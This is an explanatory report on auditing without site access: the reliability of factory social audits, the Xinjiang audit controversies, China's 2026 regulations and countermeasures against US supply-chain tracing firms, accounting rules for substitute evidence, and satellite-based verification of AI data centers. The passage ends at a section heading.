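# Substitute evidence when auditors lose access to a supply chain or an AI system

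## What an on-site audit does and how often it is right

Companies, governments and consumers depend on claims they cannot check for themselves, for example that a factory pays the legal minimum wage or that an AI model will refuse to help build a weapon. An auditor checks these claims for them, usually by inspecting the site in person. Sometimes the auditor cannot do this because the law forbids the visit, the region is dangerous, or the people on site cannot speak freely. That leaves substitute evidence, meaning evidence gathered without free access to the site or system, such as complaints, phone surveys of workers, satellite images, customs records and laboratory tests. Whether this evidence is good enough depends partly on how reliable the audit it replaces would have been, and even an ordinary audit with full access is less reliable than the word "audit" suggests.

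An audit produces assurance, which is an independent party's conclusion, at a stated level of confidence, that a claim about a site or system is true. The party giving the conclusion, called the assurer, may be an audit firm, a certifier, a regulator or an AI evaluator. Accountants work with two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the assurer gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low, though never zero, and then states that the company's statement is correct in all material respects. Limited assurance takes less work, mostly inquiries and comparisons of figures. The assurer states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company's statement is wrong, which can be true even if they examined very little.

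In a social audit, auditors check working conditions at a site by reviewing documents, walking through the premises and conducting interviews. *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025), a critical report from the advocacy group Partners for Dignity & Rights, defines social audits as inspections by private firms against local law, supplier codes of conduct or other labor standards. The audits usually end in a list of violations or a grade, without either of the accountants' formulas, so the buyer has to decide how much confidence a short list deserves.

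### From the order to the corrective plan

A brand or retailer usually starts the process by writing a code of conduct for its suppliers, or adopting the code of a certification scheme such as SA8000, and making compliance a condition of doing business. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied the records of one of the world's largest social auditing firms and found that brands nearly always chose which factories to audit. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) cites an academic analysis of one large supplier to 70 brands, which found that the brand made the factory pay the auditors in nearly half the cases. The price of an audit ranged from US$645 to US$3,700.

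The fee buys a number of "auditor days", so two auditors on site for two days count as four. The auditors' professional association treats one auditor day as the general minimum for a site with fewer than 100 workers. SMETA, a widely used audit format from the supply-chain data company Sedex, allots one to five auditor days, depending on the size of the workforce. One manager of social audits told Human Rights Watch that the contracted time also has to cover preparation and report writing. The factory may know the exact date of the visit, know only a range of dates, or have no notice at all.

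Auditors walk the factory floor and look at emergency exits, first-aid supplies, fire equipment and toilets. They read wage and working-time records and interview workers, nearly always on the premises. Human Rights Watch cites a 2020 survey of 250 fashion brands in which only 10 percent reported that their audits included off-site interviews. At the firm that Short and colleagues studied, auditors then marked a fixed set of yes-or-no indicators under headings such as child labor, working hours and minimum wage.

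The report goes to whoever paid for it, often with a plan of corrective actions, and a later visit may check whether the factory has carried them out. Certification schemes give the factory time to fix what the auditors found, then issue a certificate valid for six months to three years. The auditor cannot force a repair. Outsiders seldom see the report, and even the client's copy may leave out things the auditor saw. One auditor in Myanmar told Human Rights Watch that she submitted a draft with more than 20 findings and that her reviewer returned it with nine, because the brand wanted the factory to pass. Partners for Dignity & Rights alleges that the audit firm Intertek wrote up a single audit of a Thai garment factory in three different ways. The case was before the UK courts in 2025.

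### Why auditors miss abuse

Coaching is the simplest form of concealment. Managers tell workers what to answer and warn them that if the result is bad, the factory will lose its orders and they will lose their jobs. The threat is often believable, so even a worker with a grievance has a reason to protect the factory. Auditors try to get round coaching with indirect questions. One who worked in Thailand and Myanmar described asking workers who denied doing overtime whether they had visited the pagoda on Sunday. Such questions will not help when a government coaches the workers and threatens them with prison.

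Double bookkeeping undermines the other main source of evidence, the factory's records. The factory keeps one set of time and wage records for its own use and another for auditors that shows legal hours and correct overtime pay. An auditor who compares the payroll with the time sheets will find no discrepancy, because both have been falsified to match. Human Rights Watch's interviewees described consultancies that prepare such records and coach the staff, and one interviewee considered the practice especially common in China. Auditors have little power to challenge any of this. They cannot open a locked drawer, as *Social Auditing and Ethical Certification* (LeBaron, Rühmkorf and colleagues, 2022) points out, and they do not meet workers whom the manager has told to stay home.

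Limited time can also cause audits to miss violations. An Indonesian auditor had heard that managers were ending the contracts of pregnant workers, but the women had left by the time he arrived. Nobody had paid for the days it would have taken to trace them, so his findings did not include the allegation. By contrast, a 100-staff-day investigation of one Asian manufacturer, with off-site interviews and forensic work, uncovered several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. Human Rights Watch's source called such investigations rare. ELEVATE, a large audit firm, acknowledged in 2019 that social audits are not designed to detect forced labor and harassment, and its worker surveys found far more harassment than its audits did.

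The best-known audit failures are disasters. LeBaron and colleagues list four in the garment industry, including the 2012 fire at Ali Enterprises in Karachi, which killed 255 people three weeks after the factory was certified. Such cases show that a factory can be certified despite lethal conditions, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody compiles a list of certified factories that had no disaster.

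### Measuring the error

The largest figure in circulation comes from a Cornell University team that examined 40,458 factory audits and judged about 45 percent of them unreliable, according to its short account in The Conversation, *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. In China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits, more than half relied on falsified or unreliable information. If the 45 percent is an average over audits, the share in the other 11 countries must have been not much more than a quarter. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, as one would expect if factories were doing the falsifying. AsiaGlobal Online attributes the 45 percent to a 2021 study by Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labor relations scholar at Cornell, and counts 12 countries, while the team's own account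 implies 13.

The 45 percent figure describes the information that auditors received, so it does not mean that 45 percent of audits are wrong. An auditor may spot forged time sheets and report them, in which case the audit has partly worked, and an audit with honest paperwork can still miss harassment. The short account also gives no criterion for "unreliable".

Human Rights Watch reports that, in a second analysis from the same book, Kuruvilla and Jinsun Bae examined 21,041 audit reports from 2011 to 2017 and found few violations recorded for child labor, discrimination, forced labor, freedom of association or harassment. Forced labor violations averaged below 0.10 per audit. This could mean that forced labor is rare in audited factories, but Kuruvilla and Bae suggest that an audit of a day or two may be unable to uncover it. Harvard Business School's *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome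 Decoupling* summarizes case studies of Chinese suppliers by Kuruvilla that lend some support to that explanation. In those studies, higher audit scores from buyers were not associated with better compliance on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security.

If audits measured factories and nothing else, it would make no difference who did the auditing. Short and colleagues tested this on 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Their statistical model compares each factory with itself across visits, so that lasting differences in size or location drop out. Auditors recorded 6.5 violations per visit on average. Against that background:

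- teams with a member who had audited the factory before recorded 4 percent fewer violations;
- all-female teams recorded about 6 percent more than all-male ones, and mixed teams 7 percent more;
- each extra training course, counted for the best-trained member of the team, went with 0.14 more violations;
- when the supplier or its agent paid, auditors recorded 8 percent fewer violations than when the buyer did.

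These effects are real but small. If they are multiplied together, as the model allows, an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the supplier, would record a little over 17 percent fewer violations than a mixed-gender team of newcomers paid by the buyer. Surprise visits yielded only 0.2 more violations per audit, a difference that could easily be chance. This seems at odds with the auditors who told Human Rights Watch that advance notice invites deception, though a factory that always keeps a second set of books can deceive auditors without notice.

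Short and colleagues had no independent record of conditions in the factories, so they could show that auditors differ but not how much all of them miss. Auditors can also disagree by more than the study's averages. LeBaron and colleagues cite a case in which different firms audited the same worksites a couple of days apart and returned verdicts from "major deficiencies" to "good".

Other evidence also suggests that who pays the auditor affects the results. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, a behavioral experiment with real incentives, found that auditors were more lenient when the supplier both chose and paid them. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, used data from a global apparel brand and found that in-house auditors recorded more violations.

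### Gujarat: an audit with a second measurement

To measure how often auditors are wrong, someone with no stake in the answer has to repeat their measurements soon afterwards. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) did this for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit and, in the usual arrangement, hired and paid the auditor themselves. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors seem not to have been taking all the samples.

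The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions to new rules. They chose an auditor for each of these plants by lot and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, unannounced. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. Late that year, the colleges back-checked a sample of the plants still under the old rules, whose auditors did not know this would happen.

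Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, while back-checks found that 59 percent did. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. The table below gives the results across all pollutants; its last two rows are calculated from the published estimates.

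| Pollution readings, end of second year | Plant hires and pays the auditor | Reformed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Violations that auditors reported as compliant | at least 65% | at least 14% |
| "Compliant" readings that were really violations | at least 34% | at least 8% |

The last row gives the most useful baseline for a substitute. Under the old rules, about 44 percent of readings were over the limit. A reader who knew that and then saw a clean reading from the auditor could lower the estimate by at most ten percentage points, to 34 percent.

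The reform did far better. Better auditors don't explain the difference, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution under the new ones. Plants in the reformed group also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. It is unclear which of the changes produced these results, since the researchers introduced them together. The 65 percent figure also can't be applied to labor audits in factories. Inspectors can sample a chimney twice with the same equipment, but a frightened worker may give the same false answer to both interviewers, so a back-check of a labor audit would also need to be checked.

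### The industry's reply

Audit firms commonly answer that an audit records a site on a day or two and shouldn't be expected to show conditions during the rest of the year, but that it still finds many problems. In a press release about a service it sells, Sedex (2026) reports that, by its own count, SMETA auditors found about 1,000 critical issues a week in the 12 months to September 2025. It says they found wage-related problems, from incomplete payslips to pay below the legal minimum, at 46 percent of the worksites they visited. It also reports that auditors identified issues relating to forced labor in about 1,000 audits, and that sites resolved more than 150,000 issues of all kinds.

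These figures show that auditors find many violations. A reported violation is fairly good evidence, since a factory has every reason to contest an invented one. But the figures don't show how many violations auditors miss. Without a second check of the same sites, 1,000 audits with signs of forced labor could be most of the cases or a small fraction of them.

Because an audit is a snapshot, an auditor can't be blamed for passing a fire exit that a manager locked the following week. But that doesn't excuse missing a false time sheet, which is already false when the auditor reads it. Nor does it explain the auditors' errors in Gujarat. Ordinary variation between two visits would have produced differences in both directions, but the errors heavily favored compliance, and the false readings clustered just below the legal limit.

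## How auditors lose access

The auditors in Gujarat could enter the plants and take samples, and many of their readings were still wrong. Other auditors cannot get even that far. Access loss is the state in which an assurer cannot inspect a site or system, or can inspect it only under conditions that make the findings worthless. It has four common forms, and one site may suffer from several of them:

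- A law or government order forbids the inspection, or forbids people at the site to cooperate with it.
- The visit would put the auditor or the people on site in physical danger, as in parts of Myanmar since the 2021 coup.
- The inspected party refuses, as when a supplier turns the auditor away or an AI company will not open its training systems.
- The auditor gets in, but nobody there can speak freely.

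When a law, a war or a factory owner keeps auditors out, the missing evidence is obvious. It is harder to notice when workers are too frightened to talk, because the auditor still collects interview notes and payroll records, and the report looks like any other. Fear also limits what can replace the visit. An owner who refuses entry may be unable to stop former employees from talking elsewhere, but workers who fear the police have as much reason to mislead a telephone surveyor as an auditor.

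### Xinjiang and the withdrawal of 2020

*A Letter regarding Xinjiang from Adrian Zenz and Scott Nova* (2020) asked audit firms and certifiers to stop working in Xinjiang, a region in northwest China. Zenz studies China's policies toward its minorities, and Nova directs the Worker Rights Consortium, a labor rights group. They wrote that the government had detained more than a million Uyghurs and members of other minorities, and that anyone who contradicted its claim that Xinjiang had no forced labor faced near-certain internment. They argued that because of mass surveillance, no auditor could credibly promise to keep an interview confidential, so workers would say their labor was voluntary whether it was or not.

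This argument holds regardless of how much forced labor there is. If workers would give the same answer whether or not they were forced to work, their answers give the auditor no evidence. An audit therefore could not confirm the government's denial even if it were true.

Auditors cannot rely on managers to tell them about forced labor. According to Zenz and Nova, the government supplies minority workers to low-skilled manufacturing, and companies that don't want them probably can't refuse. Managers are no freer than workers to discuss this, and some may not know which of their employees were forced to work there.

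Several audits had nevertheless cleared factories in the region. Hetian Taida, a clothing company, ran one factory inside an internment camp and another just outside it that employed released detainees. The certifier WRAP gave the second factory a "gold" certificate, and the audit firm SGS also found it free of forced labor. The United States later banned products from both factories. When asked how it had made sure workers could speak freely, WRAP said it had taken no special measures because the factory was not inside a detention facility. Bureau Veritas found no forced labor at a spinning mill owned by Huafu Fashion, but Huafu's training manager told Chinese media that the government was sending workers to the company.

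The Worker-Driven Social Responsibility Network's *No Bar too Low* cites a 2020 advisory in which the US government warned that Chinese authorities had reportedly detained, threatened or harassed auditors, or stopped them at the airport. Auditors might also have to use a government translator who misreported what workers said.

In September 2020, Bureau Veritas, WRAP, TÜV SÜD, RINA and Sumerra said they would no longer audit in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch's *China's "Untenable Operating Environment" for Business in Xinjiang* names all five and reports that the Better Cotton Initiative, a certification scheme for cotton farms, ended its activities there soon afterwards. *Coalition Calls on Industry to Cease Audits in Uyghur Region* (2024), from the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region, attributes audit firms' departure to the repressive environment and to fear of reprisals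 against auditors and workers. Bureau Veritas and WRAP had issued clean results that Zenz and Nova criticized.

### Volkswagen's audit in Urumqi

In June 2023, Volkswagen announced an audit of a plant in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. The plant belonged to its joint venture with the Chinese state-owned carmaker SAIC. In December, Volkswagen reported that the audit had found no indications of forced labor.

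Volkswagen had hired Löning, a German human rights consultancy that is not an audit firm. Löning said Chinese law required it to work with a certified local partner, so a law firm from Shenzhen carried out the audit with two of Löning's principals present. The team reviewed documents, interviewed employees and managers, and inspected the plant. Volkswagen said Löning had applied the SA8000 labor standard. The Worker-Driven Social Responsibility Network points out that neither Löning nor the lawyers were accredited to audit against it. Markus Löning, the consultancy's founder, told the Financial Times that the audit had used SA8000 as a framework for collecting data and was not a certification.

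He also said that the audit rested mainly on documents about the plant's 197 employees, because interviews could be dangerous. Even workers who knew of a problem, he said, "cannot say that in an interview". He still stood by the audit's conduct and results. But he had conceded the critics' main point about interviews, and the documents can't make up for the lack of reliable testimony. A personnel file may show a contract, a wage and a record of hours, but it is unlikely to show whether the worker could have refused the job.

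In September 2024, the Financial Times reported on a leaked copy of the audit report. According to the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region, the law firm livestreamed the interviews to its headquarters in Shenzhen. The audit found no forced labor, but the interviewers had asked only managers about it. They asked workers questions with preset answers, such as yes or no.

Both groups that published these criticisms oppose all social audits in Xinjiang, but their most damaging points come from Löning's own statements and the leaked report. None of this proves that the plant used forced labor, and the audit did not settle whether it did. Even so, the rating agency MSCI removed a "red flag" from Volkswagen's stock after the company published the result.

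### Order No. 834 and its Article 13

By 2021 the authorities were also acting against auditors outside Xinjiang. In April of that year, Chinese security forces raided the offices of Shenzhen Verite, the local partner of the US labor nonprofit Verité, and the authorities then closed the company. According to the Wall Street Journal account excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China closes US labour auditor as tensions mount over forced labour allegations* (2021), Apple and Walt Disney had hired Verité to advise on labor issues in Chinese factories. The state newspaper Global Times, in *How US auditor Verite fabricated a report on Xinjiang* (2021), accused the Shenzhen company of inventing a report with a predetermined guilty verdict. On either account, an auditor had reason to fear that a damaging finding about Xinjiang would end its business in the rest of China.

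Five years later, on April 7, 2026, China's cabinet, the State Council, published the country's first regulation devoted to supply-chain security, Order No. 834 (Decree No. 834 in some translations). It took effect immediately. Article 13, as translated by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), applies to anyone who breaks Chinese laws or rules by "conducting investigations or other information collection activities related to industrial and supply chains" within China.

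Law firms disagree about the scope of Article 13. On the narrow reading, it prohibits nothing new. CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* describes it as a link to existing laws on national security, data and counter-espionage. Steptoe likewise calls it a cross-reference and concludes that legitimate audits remain legal, though they carry more risk if they break one of those existing laws.

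Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) reads the wording more broadly, as broad enough to cover forced-labor audits, supplier questionnaires and on-site inspections by foreign buyers. It advises companies to assume that any structured collection of supply-chain data could attract scrutiny. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, by the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, uses stronger wording. It labels the article a "Ban on Unauthorized Audits" and interprets it as a direct counter to labor audits that foreign rules require and that violate Chinese law.

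The text favors the narrow reading, since the article applies only where someone has broken another rule, and even Zhong Lun keeps that condition. But CMS itself finds it unclear whether the article could cover routine factory audits and questionnaires. An unsure supplier can avoid the risk by declining the audit, and Steptoe expects some suppliers to become less willing to cooperate. An auditor may therefore lose access to a factory that the law would have allowed them to enter.

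The order also makes it riskier to act on what an audit finds. Article 15 lets the authorities investigate foreign companies that break off normal trade with Chinese partners or discriminate against them, if this harms or could harm supply-chain security. A buyer who drops a supplier over forced labor might be investigated. Akin's *China's Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry issued rules for these investigations on June 24.

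### The countermeasures of August 5, 2026

On July 31, 2026, the US government added 43 Chinese companies to its list under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, bringing the total to 187. The act bars imports linked to Xinjiang unless the importer can rebut a presumption of forced labor. Five days later, China's Commerce Ministry issued Order No. 2 of 2026, which forbids organizations and individuals in China to do business or cooperate with six US entities. The consultancy Eurasia Group, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026), said this was the first time Beijing had sanctioned firms that help enforce the US law.

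The order contains only this ban. It freezes no assets, bars nobody from entering China and does not define "transactions" or "cooperation", according to Mondaq's *China Blacklists Six U.S. Supply Chain Tracing Providers*. But the authorities can restrict a violator's trade, access to public contracts and transfers of data abroad, and can stop people from leaving the country, according to Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China's Countermeasure List*.

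In a second analysis, Steptoe sorts three of the six by whether their work needs help from inside China. Cooperation-dependent evidence requires people or firms under the inspected party's power to agree to supply it, as when a factory hosts an auditor. Observation-based evidence comes from outside, without that party's consent. Steptoe places the Responsible Business Alliance and Verité in the first category and Altana in the second. The table applies the same test to the other three.

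| Listed entity | Evidence it supplied | Help it needs from inside China |
|---|---|---|
| Applied DNA Sciences | DNA tags and isotope tests to trace where cotton comes from | A producer's help for tagging at source; none for testing goods on sale abroad |
| Stratum Reservoir | Isotope tests of origin | None for goods on sale abroad |
| Altana Technologies | Supply-chain maps built from customs, shipping and company records | Little, though data from Chinese firms makes the maps more complete |
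| Responsible Business Alliance (RBA) | Factory audits and, through an affiliate, assessments of smelters | Sites must host auditors, pay fees and submit data |
| Verite Group | Research on labor rights | Willing partners in China |
| Human Rights in China | Reports and advocacy | Any informants there, who may no longer cooperate with it |

Applied DNA had already left most of this work. Global Times' *A GT investigation examines the funding, government ties and questionable business practices* (2026) cites a May 2026 filing in which the company reported that it had stopped testing textiles, was leaving the DNA-tagging business and mainly held cryptocurrency. The identity of "Verite Group" is less certain than most commentary suggests. Steptoe and Mondaq take it to be the labor nonprofit Verité, which the Wall Street Journal placed in Amherst, Massachusetts, but the order lists an address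 in Sterling, Virginia.

### Audits and substitutes together

Before August, a buyer who could no longer audit a Chinese factory could turn to other evidence, such as a map of its suppliers or a laboratory test of its cotton. The August order covers organizations that supply each kind. A buyer who had arranged several kinds of evidence in case one failed could have trouble getting all of them at once. Steptoe calls this a correlated risk because the providers, though they use different methods, are US organizations within reach of the same Chinese measure.

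The order can stop a factory from admitting RBA's auditors, but it cannot stop a foreign laboratory from testing a shirt bought in a shop, or Altana from reading another country's customs records. Steptoe expects China to restrict access to data instead. China had already restricted foreign access to some ship-tracking data in 2021 and to company registers in 2023.

The order may also discourage cooperation it does not mention. Morrison Foerster considers it unclear whether companies in China may still use RBA-branded questionnaires when RBA is not involved. Mondaq expects suppliers to refuse tracing and audit programs run by the six, and perhaps to hesitate over those run by others. Importers must still satisfy US customs even if their suppliers refuse.

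### The chamber's instruction and RBA's reply

On August 6, within a day of the ban, the chamber of commerce for Chinese traders in metals, minerals and chemicals told mineral companies to halt audits, training, fee payments and data submissions connected with RBA or its affiliate, the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI). It also told them to handle existing audit results and logos with caution and to look for other ways to show compliance. The ministry's order does not mention RMI, which runs a widely used program for assessing smelters and refiners, but both Steptoe and Morrison Foerster advise companies to take the chamber's broader interpretation seriously.

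The Responsible Business Alliance (RBA) did not publicly contest the order. In its *RBA Statement on China Ministry of Commerce Decision* (2026), published on August 14, it said it was complying fully, its operations outside China were unaffected and it was still supporting its members' checks on their supply chains. Three days later, the Responsible Minerals Initiative's *RBA Statement on China Ministry of Commerce Decision* (2026) extended the validity of the latest complete assessments of Chinese smelters and refiners "until further notice".

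Under the extension, an old audit stands in for a new one. A buyer who checks RMI's public list will see the same status for a Chinese smelter as before August, but the evidence behind it is getting older. The extension avoids a sudden loss of certified suppliers, and a recent assessment still has some value. But an old audit cannot show what has changed since the auditors left.

European buyers face the same problem, although China aimed the order at US enforcement. In October 2025, the European Commission recognized RMI's program for tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, so EU importers can rely on it for part of their legal duties. Steptoe notes that a large share of the tin, tungsten and gold smelters in the program are Chinese. Companies can apply to the Chinese authorities for an exemption from the ban, but Steptoe found no established practice for a case like this.

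### Beijing's reasons

The Commerce Ministry justified the countermeasures by saying that the United States had punished Chinese companies on the pretext of "so-called forced labor", in violation of international law, and that the six entities had assisted it. The ministry also said the US action undermined China's sovereignty, security and development interests, according to Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026). In Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026), a spokesperson called the response "generally restrained" and threatened further measures if Washington added restrictions.

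China also denies the underlying allegation. Its embassy in Washington called the claim of forced labor in Xinjiang an outright lie and said that Chinese law forbids forced labor and that workers of every ethnic group in the region choose their jobs freely. The *Weekly Report on Trade-Related Measures and Legal Services* (Shenzhen Business Development Promotion Center, 2026) includes both this statement and the text of the order.

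The charge of assisting US enforcement is easier to support for some of the six than for others. Global Times documents Altana's contracts with US customs and the Department of Homeland Security. The order cites no particular audit, report or data transfer by RBA. Chinese commentators summarized by Morrison Foerster allege that RBA's audit rules made suppliers prove they used no materials or labor from Xinjiang, and that its records helped US authorities seize goods. The Chinese authorities have not endorsed that explanation. Global Times makes the sounder objection that an isotope test can estimate where cotton grew but can't show how workers were recruited or paid.

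### Since August

Like private auditors, government investigators are now losing access, even though they have legal powers of their own. In May and August 2026, China's Justice Ministry barred people from assisting two European Union investigations into foreign subsidies, one involving the security equipment company Nuctech and the other the online retailer JD.com, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026). The Shenzhen center's bulletin of August 24, 2026 reports that the ministry ruled on the JD.com case on August 19, finding that the EU's cross-border inquiries amounted to improper jurisdiction over Chinese entities.

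Entering China may also become harder. State Council Order No. 841, in force since September 15, lets officials refuse visas and entry to foreigners on China's countermeasure list. The August order lists organizations and contains no entry ban, so it is unclear how Order No. 841 affects their staff.

Trade tensions partially eased in November, but the six got no relief. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) describes a concession to companies that China had placed on a different list in April 2025.

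On November 30, three US agencies warned companies about Order No. 834 and five other Chinese orders. A State Department fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026), says that routine supply-chain due diligence "could" lead to penalties. But its examples of enforcement concern the EU investigations and rare earths, and none involves an auditor punished under Article 13. According to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*, China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that its laws were defensive and that companies operating legally had no cause for concern. That assurance is of little help to auditors who cannot tell which inspections the law allows.

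## What it takes for other evidence to stand in for an inspection

Evidence that is good enough to supplement an inspection may be too weak to replace one. A phone survey or laboratory test is supplementary evidence if the auditor adds it to an inspection, and substitute evidence if it takes the inspection's place. An auditor who has walked through a factory and then phones 50 workers can compare their answers with what she saw, so a misleading survey may do little harm. If she never got in, the same survey could decide her conclusion, and she would have nothing to check it against.

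### Written rules for a missing inspection

Financial auditing has written rules for doing without an inspection. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), and national boards adopt them, sometimes with additions. ISA 501 covers stock counts, ISA 505 covers written confirmations from outsiders, and ISA 500 covers audit evidence in general.

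Managers can inflate a company's profit by reporting stock that doesn't exist. Where stock is large enough to matter, the UK Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501* (2009) requires auditors to attend the count, watch how the staff carry it out, inspect the goods and recount some of them. Auditors may stay away only if attendance is "impracticable", which can include a threat to their safety but not general inconvenience. Difficulty, time and cost do not excuse an auditor from a procedure that has no alternative.

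An auditor who cannot attend the stock count must look for other evidence that the stock existed and was in good condition. The standard's example is the paperwork from later sales. If a company bought a machine in November and sold it in January, the machine presumably existed at the December count. If no alternative procedure yields enough evidence, the auditor must modify the opinion, in the extreme case by declining to give one. ICAEW's *Considerations for remote inventory audit testing*, guidance from a British accountants' body, suggests counting on another date and adjusting for the goods that came and went in between, but warns that this may not produce enough evidence, partly because the auditor must also establish the goods' condition at year end.

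Australia has a broader rule that covers any essential procedure. If factors outside the auditor's control prevent such a procedure in rare and exceptional circumstances, Australia's standards board (AUASB) requires the auditor to perform an alternative where possible and document what happened.

ISA 505 covers letters that an auditor sends to outsiders, for example to ask a customer how much it owes the company being audited. In AUASB's published text, if the company refuses to let the auditor send the letter, the auditor must ask why, look for evidence that the reason is genuine, reconsider the risk of fraud and try other procedures. If the customer simply doesn't reply, the auditor can check whether it later paid the bill. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* gives two cases in which no alternative will do: only outsiders hold the information, or the risk of collusion inside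 the company is so high that the auditor cannot rely on anything the company supplies. An auditor faces much the same problem as in the second case when a factory keeps two sets of books.

ISA 500 ranks evidence by source. According to AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence* (2022), the Australian edition, the following generally holds:

- Independent sources outside the company make evidence more reliable.
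- The company's own records are more reliable if it has effective controls over them.
- What the auditor obtains directly is better than what the auditor infers or hears about.
- Documents are better than spoken accounts, and originals are better than copies.

The standard warns of important exceptions, such as when an independent source doesn't know the facts. Social auditors may need to reverse the preference for documents, since what a worker says freely away from the factory is better evidence of her hours than a time sheet her manager prepared for the auditor. Under the standard, enquiry, which means asking people, may reveal a misstatement but ordinarily cannot show on its own that there is none. A worker survey with no other evidence behind it has the same limitation.

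The IAASB is revising all three standards. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains that the draft of ISA 500 would require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information, whereas the current text only requires them to consider it. The draft also lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Comments are due by December 15, 2026, and IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) schedules consultation on the stock and confirmation standards for February 2027. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets target dates for the final versions of late 2027 for ISA 500 and early 2028 for the other two.

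### Four tests for a substitute

Stock is a fairly easy case, because buying and selling it leaves records with other companies. A worker's inability to quit may leave no invoice anywhere. Still, the accountants' rules suggest four questions to ask about any substitute:

- Does it bear on the same fact as the inspection?
- Could it have come out otherwise?
- Who controls the channel through which it reaches the assurer?
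- Does it share an origin with the other evidence?

Evidence cannot stand in for an inspection if it concerns the wrong fact. Under ISA 500, for example, proof that stock exists is no substitute for proof of its value. Likewise, an isotope test does not show how a cotton grower recruits workers. Where the search starts also matters. An auditor looking for debts that a company has hidden will learn nothing from checking the debts it recorded, and should look at later payments and unpaid invoices instead. Similarly, a survey that samples from the payroll will miss anyone the factory keeps off it.

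Evidence is useless to the assurer if it would have been the same whether or not the claim was true, which was the problem with interviews in Xinjiang. The confirmation rules address a milder version of this problem. A customer may sign a letter agreeing that it owes a certain sum without checking, so the auditor can leave the amount blank and ask the customer to fill it in. This prevents careless agreement, but fewer customers will reply. A surveyor can likewise ask workers how many hours they worked last week instead of whether the factory obeyed the legal limit.

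An auditor under ISA 505 keeps control of the channel by choosing whom to ask, checking the addresses, sending the requests and having the replies come back directly. Replies that arrive through the company or from an unexpected sender are suspect, and an unusually low or high number of replies can be a warning of fraud. A factory manager who hands out the survey link or supplies the phone numbers controls the channel, even if an outside firm wrote the questions. The concern with published data is that the company could have influenced it. Under ISA 500, information counts as less open to influence by any one user if its provider gives it to the public or sells it to many customers.

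Shared origin is the easiest of these problems to miss, because each document can look sound on its own. Three newspaper articles that quote the same former employee contain only one person's testimony. A poor channel or a shared origin makes evidence less valuable, but not necessarily worthless. No amount of evidence helps if it concerns the wrong fact or would have come out the same way whatever the truth was.

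### Cooperation, observation and what a government can block

A government can block evidence that depends on cooperation by threatening the people who would supply it, and a single order can cover every factory in the country. When the evidence comes from observation, the government has nobody to threaten, because the observer and often the records are abroad. It instead has to hide the activity or cut off the data at its source.

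Arms control has relied on this difference for decades. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the first few nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union could be verified only by "national technical means", such as each side's own satellites and radar. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for possible AI treaties, between methods that a country can use on its own, such as satellite images and customs data, and inspections that the suspected country must approve. It also describes how a country could evade the remote methods, for example by putting a data center underground or buying chips through shell companies.

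Wasil and colleagues count whistleblowers among the methods that need no approval. But in this report's terms, whistleblowers are cooperation-dependent, because an employee has to decide to talk while still within the government's reach. Wasil and colleagues also concede that a determined government might physically or digitally prevent employees from making contact.

Observation can also depend on data from inside the country. When China restricted foreign access to ship-tracking data in 2021, the signals available in Chinese waters reportedly fell by 45 to 90 percent, according to Steptoe. The assurer therefore has to ask where each input comes from, even when the map or database was made abroad.

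Evidence that is hard to block may still reveal little about the fact at issue. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect AI data centers drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. It cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which used satellite images and public documents to locate facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a wider search could find more. But locating a data center does not reveal what its owner is running inside, and a satellite image of a factory cannot show whether the workers are free to resign.

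### How much one report should change an estimate

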